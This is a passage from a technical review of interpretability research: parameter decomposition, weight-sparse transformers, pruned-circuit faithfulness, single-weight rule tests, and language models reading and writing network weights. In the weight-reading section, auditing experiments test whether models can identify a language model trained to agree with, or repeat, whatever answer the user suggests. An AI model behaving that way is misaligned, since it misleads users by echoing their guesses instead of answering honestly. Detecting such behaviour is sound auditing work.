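Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to transformers. In a two-layer model trained to continue repeated sequences, it recovered the two steps of an induction head. They also applied it to GPT-2 small with two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The two sentences needed 96 pieces in total. Two pieces in the first MLP layer were active only on Kobe Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods". Suppressing either athlete's pieces in the original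 model made his sport a much less likely prediction and had little effect on the other sentence. GPT-2 could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf. Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP layer, much earlier than Meng and colleagues had concluded. However, two sentences are very little data for splitting up a whole model.

Goodfire's May 2026 version is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Its training program removes pieces at random and also searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage. VPD also adds a penalty on pieces that matter on many texts.

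### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Braun and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer they had trained, which has 67 million parameters. They split the 24 matrices in its layers, which hold about 28 million weights, but not the embedding matrix. VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces. On average, about 205 of the 9,972 matter at any one token position.

Each piece contains 1,536 numbers if it comes from an attention matrix and 3,840 if it comes from an MLP layer. The 205 pieces therefore contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, which is 1–3% of the weights in the layers. The complete set of pieces contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, so it isn't necessarily smaller than the original weights.

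The predictions get somewhat worse when the model runs on the needed pieces alone:

| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Training compute recovered is the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss. With only the most important pieces, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 8% of its training. The 8% figure makes the result look worse than the losses do, because a model improves fastest early in training. An increase in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 27%.

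Braun and colleagues found only one other figure for this measure. It was 10% for GPT-4, after OpenAI's researchers replaced the activations of one layer with an approximation built from 16 million features. VPD replaced all the layers, but the two models differ so much in size that the percentages are hard to compare.

### Removing the wrong unneeded pieces

The decomposition does much worse on the third requirement when the search for harmful removals runs for longer:

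| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original, in nats | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces makes the predictions far worse than uniform guessing. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would be at most 10.8 nats from the original.

Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search. Even unused parts of a network produce a little noise because features overlap, and a thorough enough search can add up this noise until it changes the output. They have no principled answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the removals researchers are likely to want in practice. They expect that much more robustness is achievable, and say it's unclear whether the current level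 is enough to combine explanations of single texts into larger ones.

In one example, the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 58.6%. The researchers looked for a small set of pieces sufficient for this prediction and found six. Some carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the others respond to "lost" and favour object pronouns. With everything else removed, these six pieces give "her" a probability of 89.5%.

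The six pieces outperform the original model when everything else is removed. But when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to remove, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%, because the six pieces don't counteract the parts of the model that favour other words. A set chosen to withstand adversarial removal had 150 pieces, and even then the adversary could reduce the probability to 44.3%. The researchers didn't try to interpret all 150. They suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw, since researchers usually check a circuit by removing everything else at once.

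### Attention spread over several heads

The query matrices of a layer's heads stack into one matrix, so a single piece can contribute to the queries of all of them. In the second layer of the test model, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others also favour recent tokens. Braun and colleagues traced this to one query piece and one key piece, which matter on about 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, respectively. The model uses rotary position embeddings, so the dot product of the two pieces depends on the distance between tokens, and it is largest for nearby ones. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens across these heads.

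The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This makes heads attend to the most recent boundary, some over short distances and some over long ones. Another query piece responds to words such as "is" and "was", and matches key pieces for "it" and "there". Together, these pieces detect phrases like "there is", but they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

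If a single mechanism is spread across several heads in this way, the head-by-head tables of Elhage and colleagues break it into pieces. Transcoders don't help with this either, because they replace only MLP layers.

### Editing emoticons by hand

A piece that reads one thing and writes another should be easy to edit. Braun and colleagues found a piece in the third MLP layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but rarely to colons elsewhere. They kept its row and replaced its column with a multiple of the unembedding vector for "o". The edited model then predicted a surprised face for every kind of emoticon, and its predictions on other text changed little.

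They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the tokens near an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers say they picked emoticons because a few pieces seemed to handle only emoticons. The manual edit is still better evidence of understanding than a trained one, since they predicted its effect from what the piece reads and writes.

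### Compared with transcoders

When Braun and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final predictions and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When both were trained on the same objective, VPD had no consistent lead, though it held up better on an objective it wasn't trained for.

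The researchers compared how interpretable the units are by giving a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asking it to pick the odd one out. The model did about equally well with VPD's pieces and standard transcoder features, as long as low importances didn't count as active.

Transcoders and VPD differ most clearly when they are given more units. Larger transcoders split general features into narrower ones, so the features depend partly on how many the researchers asked for. VPD used about the same number of pieces whether it was given half or four times the original number. The third requirement should lead to this result, because a mechanism split into many narrow pieces would give wrong outputs whenever some of the other pieces stayed in.

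### Factoring a matrix without training a substitute

Training a decomposition takes a lot of text and computation. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a cheaper method that approximates a finished model's matrix directly as a product:

W ≈ AB

Most entries of A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The program chooses the non-zero entries to keep the matrix's output as accurate as possible on a small sample of text.

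Sparse Weight Decomposition kept the increase in loss below 0.001 nats for one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small using 16,384 tokens of text. Transcoders needed about 2 million tokens for a similar result. In Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, 2,048 tokens were enough for one matrix. Sparse Weight Decomposition also needed fewer connections to reproduce the model's behaviour on tasks such as choosing the right pronoun.

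Errors accumulate when the method replaces every matrix. Replacing all 48 matrices in GPT-2's layers with versions that used about a third as many non-zero weights gave a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the non-zero values on another 16 million tokens lowered the loss to 3.44.

The comparison with VPD is less informative. The original VPD never matched the other methods' loss on the GPT-2 matrix, even after 1.6 billion tokens, so Yan and colleagues trained a modified version to reproduce the matrix's output. Its objective penalises high importances and errors in that output, without the random and adversarial removals that are central to VPD. The comparison also counts connections, which favours a method designed to have few of them.

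Sparse Weight Decomposition also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. If we rotated the stream, as RMSNorm allows, it would find different units for the same function, because a rotation generally turns a vector with few non-zero entries into one with many. VPD's pieces would rotate with the stream, since a rotated column times a row is still a column times a row. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units from Sparse Weight Decomposition aren't unique and can vary with the text sample, the starting values and the number of non-zero entries.

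A and B can also be fitted to the weights without any text. With 75% fewer non-zero entries than the original matrix, this version was closer to the original weights (relative error 0.37 against 0.42), but the version fitted to text gave better predictions. As in the small matrix, the weights don't show which inputs matter.

### Objections to parameter decomposition

Training can separate two mechanisms only if some texts use one without the other. If a model used several mechanisms on every token, the penalties would not push training to separate them. VPD can still isolate mechanisms that are used often. It isolated the pieces that attend to the previous token, which matter almost everywhere.

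Another concern is that the list of needed pieces comes from the second network, a transformer that nobody has interpreted. That network could in principle do part of the computation itself by switching the right pieces on and off. Random and adversarial removal limit this, because the second network sets only the lowest value each factor can take. How well they limit it depends on how hard the adversary searches, and VPD's results get much worse under a long search.

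Even a perfect split of the weights would leave the nonlinear steps unexplained. Many pieces feed the same neuron, and GELU's effect on their sum depends on all of them together. Braun and colleagues draw attribution graphs with the pieces as nodes, but they note that such a graph is not enough to compute the model's output. Early measurements suggest that the pieces interact more simply than they might have, but the team calls this evidence far from definitive. The team also has no general way to measure how simple a piece is.

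## Are networks with few non-zero weights easier to read?

Parameter decomposition looks for a simpler description of a trained model's weights. Another approach is to train a simpler model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight has no effect on the model's output for any text, so there are far fewer connections to explain.

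### Training with mostly zeros

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn from Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two of its four weights and a step produces 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, the program stores 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. It still calculates gradients for the zeros, so a weight can come back if an update moves it further from zero than one of the surviving weights. The share of non-zero weights usually falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, counting embeddings and biases.

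One part of the network stays dense, a table that adds a score to each possible next token based on the current token, like the direct table of Elhage and colleagues. Because of this table, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

Superposition saves dimensions, but in a sparse model non-zero weights are scarcer than dimensions. Spreading a feature over ten dimensions would take ten weights to write it and ten more to read it, so giving the feature its own dimension takes fewer weights. Single entries of the residual stream are also more likely to be meaningful, because rotating the stream would turn most of the zeros into non-zero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the big advantage of weight sparsity is that the connections are certain to be sparse and free of interference weights.

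Setting weights to zero after training may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image model made its weights more modular but didn't make its computation more modular. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead limit activations, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. This makes the neurons easier to describe but leaves the weights dense.

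### Finding the circuit for one task

Even a model with a million non-zero weights is too big to read all at once, so Gao and colleagues studied one task at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code.

For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the model that can do it. The program gives every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a single entry of a head's query, key or value, or an entry of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. The program trains the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. The nodes left on form the circuit, and its size is the number of non-zero weights connecting them. The target loss is usually 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of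 86% for the right answer.

Circuits in a sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task dropped sharply.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string can start with a single or a double quotation mark, and it has to end with the same kind. In code such as print("hello"), the opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, and so do the closing mark and bracket. The circuit that chooses the closing token has 12 nodes and nine weights:

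| Weights | From | To | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stream entry 207 | Neuron 863 | Detects an opening double mark |
| 1 | Stream entry 205 | Neuron 2790 | Detects an opening single mark |
| 2 | Both neurons | Stream entry 985 | Signals an opening mark of either kind |
| 2 | Both neurons | Stream entry 460 | Positive for a double mark, negative for a single one |
| 1 | Stream entry 985 | Key of an attention head | Lets the head find the opening mark |
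| 1 | Stream entry 460 | Value of the same head | Lets the head copy the kind of mark |
| 1 | Value of the head | Stream entry 83 | Writes the kind of mark at the last token |

The two neurons are in the first MLP layer, and the head is in a much later layer. The real weights vary in size, but we can use round numbers to follow the calculation. Suppose each neuron's activation is 1 when it detects its mark and 0 otherwise, and every weight is 1 except the one from the single-mark neuron to entry 460, which is −1. Entry 985 is then 1 at an opening mark of either kind and 0 at all other tokens. Entry 460 is 1 at an opening double mark, −1 at an opening single mark, and 0 at all other tokens.

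The head's query at the last token is a positive constant, say 6. The attention score is 6 × 1 = 6 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. If there are ten other tokens, the opening mark gets a share of the attention equal to e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or 0.976. The head therefore adds 0.976 to entry 83 if the string began with a double mark, and −0.976 if it began with a single one. The unembedding then raises the logit for the closing double mark if the value is positive, and for the closing single mark if it is negative.

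On ordinary code, entry 83 is also positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, and other nodes have less consistent meanings. Together, the two neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 non-zero weights, and the circuit uses nine of them. A single neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536. The researchers hope that, with so few connections, people could find such a circuit without first choosing a task.

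A circuit for nested lists is harder to read. The model has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. This supports the explanation better than the circuit's small size does, because the researchers hadn't used these mistakes to find the circuit. But their diagram is simplified. It shows four weights, while the six main channels have 283 non-zero weights, and the neurons and attention channels left out of the diagram have another 1,217.

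### What the zeros cost

In a model of fixed size, more zeros make the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improves both. The models in this comparison had between 0.9 and 14.8 million non-zero weights. Keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights was still unsolved in November 2026, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

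Models with few non-zero weights, called sparse models, take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, even though in principle they need only two operations per non-zero weight. GPUs are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix units but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip, so it is usually faster to multiply by all the zeros as well.

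Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones, and have tried training a sparse model alongside a dense model that was already trained, with learned translations between their activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A test on another task had a weaker effect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models also remain unexplained.

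### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit can do a task well without showing how the full model does it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the method with two-layer models trained on short stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was less clear. The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they could misrepresent the model.

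First, pruning found a circuit for a task that makes no sense. The natural next word after "when leo went to the woods," is "he", but Drori pruned for a circuit that predicts "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. About 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronouns.

Pruning could also remove an important step. In one complete model, a head found the name by attending strongly to it when predicting the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value entries were active almost only on names.

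Some nodes changed their meaning. One was positive on male names in the complete model and negative on female names in the circuit.

Finally, many circuits failed on sentences that the complete model got right. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the two people always had different genders. A circuit can get these right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the complete model still chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on choosing the opposite gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that gave the right pronoun a near-zero probability in these sentences.

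Normalisation may be part of the cause. Switching off most nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the last normalisation then scales up what remains. A contribution that hardly mattered in the complete model can therefore determine the circuit's output. When Drori kept the complete model's normalisation divisors, the circuits had to be much larger, but they didn't reliably generalise better.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. In a reply below the post, someone apparently from the OpenAI team writes that they had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, but calls the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change "very crisp". In another reply,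 a commenter recommends letting an adversary choose which of the other nodes to switch off, as in parameter decomposition. Gao and colleagues had already written that their circuits didn't meet the strictest standards of faithfulness. Doubts about faithfulness apply less to the nested-list explanation, because it predicted errors in the complete model.

### A written rule for each weight

Another way to avoid the problem is to remove only one weight and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this to test whether people could describe when a single weight matters. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then used these places to generate up to 100 candidate rules, written as short Python functions. A rule might be "the current token is a digit".

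To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. They also did the opposite, restoring it only where the rule didn't apply. This gives two scores:

recovery = (L_removed − L_rule) / (L_removed − L_full)

inverse = (L_removed − L_elsewhere) / (L_removed − L_full)

Each L is an average loss. L_full is the loss of the complete model, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and the other two are losses with the weight restored in only some places. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1.

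A rule passes with a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, provided that it applies to no more than half of all tokens. A random rule that applied to half the tokens would get about 0.5 on both scores. In the strictest test, a rule also had to do reliably well on new text, so that one lucky sample wasn't enough:

| Model | Share of non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
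| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison, since they learned from the same stories. Sparse training helped there, but about nine in ten of the sparse model's non-zero weights still failed the test. Weights with larger effects were easier to describe, and the sparse models had more of them. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. In a less strict test, switching language models changed the results by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models tested stayed the same.

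Some weights may fail only because the rules are too simple. The researchers scored each rule by the lower of its recovery and 1 − inverse, so a perfect rule scores 1. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. Its best rule scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, which doesn't show whether a string is open. The best score rose to 0.83 when rules could also use the eight tokens before it. Rules of this kind still can't easily express grammar, meaning, or anything that depends on distant text.

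Individual weights can also reveal more than a neuron's activation does. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is most active on verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Not all of the rules for its 20 strongest input weights passed, but they suggest that six of these weights raise its activation on speech verbs, three others lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to punctuation.

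The test shows when a weight matters, but not how it contributes. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule is that it matters when the current token is "import" or "from", two words used to load other code in Python. Restoring the weight only at these words recovered its whole effect on the loss. The rule doesn't show what the neuron fed by this weight computes, or how that neuron changes the prediction.

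## Can a language model read another network's weights?

Takehi and colleagues at MIT showed a language model the weights themselves, which the model that wrote rules for single weights never saw. They had GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, and they also printed the weights of smaller networks as text and asked Astra what each network did. They call reading, repairing and writing weights in this way weight-space programming. They posted this work on 2 November 2026, and other groups began publishing follow-up studies the next day.

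### What Astra could use

The post's summary describes Astra as telling what a network does "just by looking at the raw weights". That is true of only some of the experiments, as Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. In others, Astra could write Python programs or see part of what the network did:

| What Astra could use | Task | Weights | Result |
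|---|---|---|---|
| Printed numbers only | Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | 4 of 4 |
| Printed numbers only | Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | 3 of 3 |
| Printed numbers and a recording of one failure | Repair a network that drives a car in a physics game | 171,664 | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Python, without running the network | Find the copying heads in three small language models | 7.2 million each | All found, no false alarms |
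| Python, without running the network | Tell which of two language models agrees with whatever the user suggests | 270 million each | 0 of 4 |
| Python and attention patterns | The same | 270 million each | 3 of 3 |

A model with Python can multiply the matrices in a program and look at the results, as a researcher would. A model without it has to do all the arithmetic itself as it reads and reasons. Astra can do a surprising amount of this arithmetic. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, gave it the colour values of a 100 × 150 image as a plain list of 45,000 numbers, without the image's dimensions. Astra correctly guessed that the image was a playing card and "probably the Jack of Spades".

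### Naming a game

The four game networks play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. The MIT team trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays the game many times and adjusts the weights to raise the score. The prompt explained that each cell's five inputs stand for the player, moving objects, rewards, obstacles and the previous frame. Each network therefore has 500 inputs, each connected to 32 neurons, so 16,000 of its 17,253 weights are in the first layer.

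In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom row to keep a ball in play, so the input for the player is always 0 in the other nine rows. A weight from an input that is always 0 has a gradient of 0, so it keeps its small random starting value, while training changes the weights from the bottom row. The first layer's weights therefore show where each kind of object appeared. According to Maier, the post explains Astra's answer along these lines: the player's weights lie along the bottom row, so the player must be a paddle and the game must be Breakout. Astra gave this answer 99% confidence.

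Takehi and colleagues consider such results well beyond what they would expect from humans. Goedecke (2026) disagrees in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. Three lines of Python can plot the size of the weights leaving each cell as a heatmap, in which the paddle and the Pac-Man maze are easy to recognise.

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the test. They showed each of the four networks three times to Astra and three times to Claude Opus 5.5, and both models named the game correctly all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance. So the models had been reading the weights, not just guessing from what they knew about games. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed, answering "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks.

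Shuffling destroys the layout along with everything else in a matrix, so this control can't show whether Astra had worked out anything beyond the layout. Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three further games and asked Astra about each one three times:

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing" | The nine holes, the danger in some of them, and the name of the game | That "do nothing" is the hit; it thought stepping on a mole was enough |
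| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge its bullets | The goal on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | That the ship fires the hazards; it called the game Frogger every time |
| A shooter stays in the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets | In one run of three, that "up" and "down" must fire at something | In the other runs, the shooting; in all three, that a missed shot can come back and hit the player |

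Astra did read the layout from the weights. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for less time, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it mostly missed rules that don't concern position, such as what an action does. To read those rules, one has to follow the weights through the later layers to the outputs. Astra worked out the shooting in only one run, by reasoning that a player who never leaves one row can't be using "up" and "down" to move, although the network had strong weights for both.

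### Guesses from familiar data

Kundu also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks whose first-layer weights don't form a picture. These networks play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, and a byte's number doesn't correspond to a place on the screen. Reading only the printed weights, Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It found the bytes with unusually large weights and, for Pong and Breakout, recognised their numbers from published lists of what each byte stores. In Breakout, for example, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. Kundu counts finding the bytes as reading and identifying what they store as recall. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude also found the bytes that stood out, but it didn't recall a matching list and got all five attempts wrong.

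Another test used networks for four standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs until every network had 8 inputs and 4 outputs, so that the shape would not reveal the problem. Kundu had accidentally chosen the shape of the LunarLander problem, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu used 10 inputs and 5 outputs instead, Claude named another benchmark with that shape in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, it noticed that some inputs were unused and named the right problem every time. In one of them, it recognised the unused inputs because their weights still had the pattern of their random starting values.

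Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, designed a control to distinguish reading a network's weights from remembering. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools, the printed weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Some were trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes. Developers nearly always number these classes in the same order, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at outputs 2 to 7.

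Claude named CIFAR-10 with a confidence of 90% or more, and part of its evidence was sound. In the last layer, seven neurons have weights of one sign to the four vehicle outputs and of the opposite sign to the six animal outputs. But this could be the sign of someone who understands the network or of someone who remembers the usual order. Ahmed therefore rearranged the outputs, which moved the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7:

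| Output | Usual class | Class after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bird | Aeroplane |
| 4 | Deer | Automobile |
| 5 | Dog | Ship |
| 7 | Horse | Truck |

Renumbering the outputs does not change how well the network recognises photographs. A reader who traced the weights from the pixels to the outputs could still discover that output 4 responds to cars. Claude found the group 2, 4, 5 and 7, but concluded that the groups matched the standard order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, for example taking the automobile and the truck for a deer and a horse.

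Claude made similar mistakes with less familiar images. It said that all three networks trained on photographs of fast food were trained on CIFAR-10. Another network classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs and identified its output for trees as "frog".

However, its arithmetic was often good. It correctly inferred from the normalisation layers that one network had stopped training after about three steps. These layers keep a running estimate of how much their inputs vary. In the software Ahmed used, the estimate starts at 1, and each step replaces it with 90% of the old value plus 10% of the new measurement. If the measurements are close to zero, the estimate after three steps is about 0.9³, or 0.729, and many of the stored values were near this.

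Ahmed ran the reordering test only once, and says it may be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply. So the test shows where Claude's class names came from, but not whether Claude could have done better with a calculator.

Researchers can also test a reader by changing the weights in ways that leave the network's function the same, such as reordering the neurons. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, using small networks that each store a picture of one of six shapes. A simple program that recognised the shape from statistics of the weights was right 96.7% of the time, but only 24.2% of the time after the researchers reordered and rescaled the neurons, although the pictures hadn't changed. Language models are harder to test because they can give different answers to the same prompt. Using 720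 answers from two language models, the researchers found that a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily show that rewriting the network's weights changed how a model answers.

### Finding copying heads with a program

The MIT team's language models predict text one character at a time. The researchers removed the embedding and unembedding matrices, so Astra couldn't tell which character was which or run the models on text. It could still do calculations on the remaining matrices in Python, and it found exactly the heads that copy earlier text. It did this by multiplying the QK and OV matrices, as Elhage and colleagues had done, although nobody had mentioned this method to it.

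Kundu repeated the test with Claude and three newly trained models. Claude listed the strongest copying head in all 15 runs, and every head it listed had a higher measured score than every head it left out. It did worse at naming the language of the training text, which was Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, or English. It answered "English" in all 15 runs and was right in five. Claude estimated that the Python model distinguished 75 to 100 characters and the others 26 to 38, which was a useful clue, but it attributed every estimate to English text. Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts, with 48% to 62% confidence.

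Researchers had already described the pattern that copying leaves in a model's matrix products, and this pattern appears whatever text the model learned from. No comparable method exists for telling English from romanised Japanese when the characters are missing.

Something similar may explain why Claude did better than Astra at spotting the overly agreeable model. In Kundu's version, the two models answered multiple-choice questions, and one had learned to repeat the answer the user suggested. Claude got the embedding matrix and the vocabulary, and looked for heads that copy labels such as "A" or "3" from the prompt to the output. It picked the right model in all six runs, but there were only three pairs of models, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the fault is copying a label.

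### Turning a network back into a program

Astra also wrote networks from scratch. The MIT researchers gave it the rules of Breakout and a network of 20,486 weights, all zero, and it filled in the values in one reply without testing them. Goworek and colleagues had Astra do this again and then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, in separate sessions, to translate such a network into Python code. Both models could analyse the weights with Python but couldn't run the network or simulate the game.

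Claude and Astra each produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9. According to both models, two neurons follow the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. The translation took Claude about six minutes and Astra about four.

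Networks like this one are much easier to read than trained ones. Goworek and colleagues compared it with a network trained to play the game:

| | Written by Astra | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that aren't zero | 4% | Nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

With so many zeros, a reader has few connections to follow. Large weights also make neurons act like switches. One of Kundu's networks, written by Claude, drives a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One of its neurons computes tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity and tanh is a curve that stays between −1 and 1. The output is 1.00 at a velocity of 0.01 and −1.00 at −0.01, so it shows whether the car is moving right or left. With a weight of 0.08 instead of 1000, the outputs would be 0.0008 and −0.0008. Such a neuron has no clear "on" and "off",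 and its effect depends on what many other neurons add.

Most importantly, Astra assigned each neuron a function before choosing the weights. Training has no such step and can spread one function over many neurons or give one neuron several. Goworek and colleagues translated only networks that language models had written, so the perfect match in 49,189 states doesn't show that anyone could translate a trained network the same way.

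Many of the tasks people train networks to do can't be written as a short program. When the researchers asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy, while a trained network with the same architecture reached 96.7%. A program that compares each image with the average image of each digit reached 82.0%.

### A benchmark of 1,461 problems

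*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on a wider range of problems. Its Weight Engineering Benchmark (WEBench) has 210 tasks on small networks, such as finding a network's largest possible output, repairing damaged weights and merging two networks. Each task has at least three versions, mostly with different networks. Astra could use Python and run a network up to 50 times, but couldn't train anything. It passed 1,218 of the 1,461 versions, or 83%.

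| What determines the right answer | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 100% |
| The weights and a statistical model stated in the task | 256 of 271 | 94% |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra didn't get | 514 of 742 | 69% |

If the weights alone determine the answer, the task is a mathematical problem, though sometimes a hard one. In one example, a network feeds its activations back into itself at every step and contains six counters. Astra had to calculate how many steps each output takes to start repeating. The number can exceed ten trillion, and a single run covers only 1,024 steps. Astra read the lengths of the counters' cycles from the weights and combined them using a theorem from number theory. For instance, two counters with cycles of 4 and 9 steps are both back at the start after 36 steps. Astra solved all 20 instances without running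 the network.

Trained weights accounted for 241 of the 243 failures. In 228 cases, the answer also depended on data Astra hadn't seen, such as photographs. The weights determine a network's output for any photograph, but they don't show which photographs it will get.

In one example, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a dog-breed classifier so that each pair of similar breeds would count as one class. It gave each pair the average of the two breeds' weights, or something close to it, and all ten attempts failed. If a photograph gives the right breed a logit of 8, the similar breed 2 and an unrelated class 6, the pair's average is 5 and the unrelated class wins. Taking the larger of the two weights for each input works on eight of the ten networks. The inputs to this layer are never negative, so this rule gives the pair a logit of at least 8 for the same photograph. When the researchers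 told Astra that the inputs are never negative, it found the rule itself.

Astra could have checked some of its assumptions by running the network. When the answer depended on unseen data, it failed 41% of the instances where it never ran the network and 20% of those where it did. The two groups contained different tasks, so running the network may not explain the difference.

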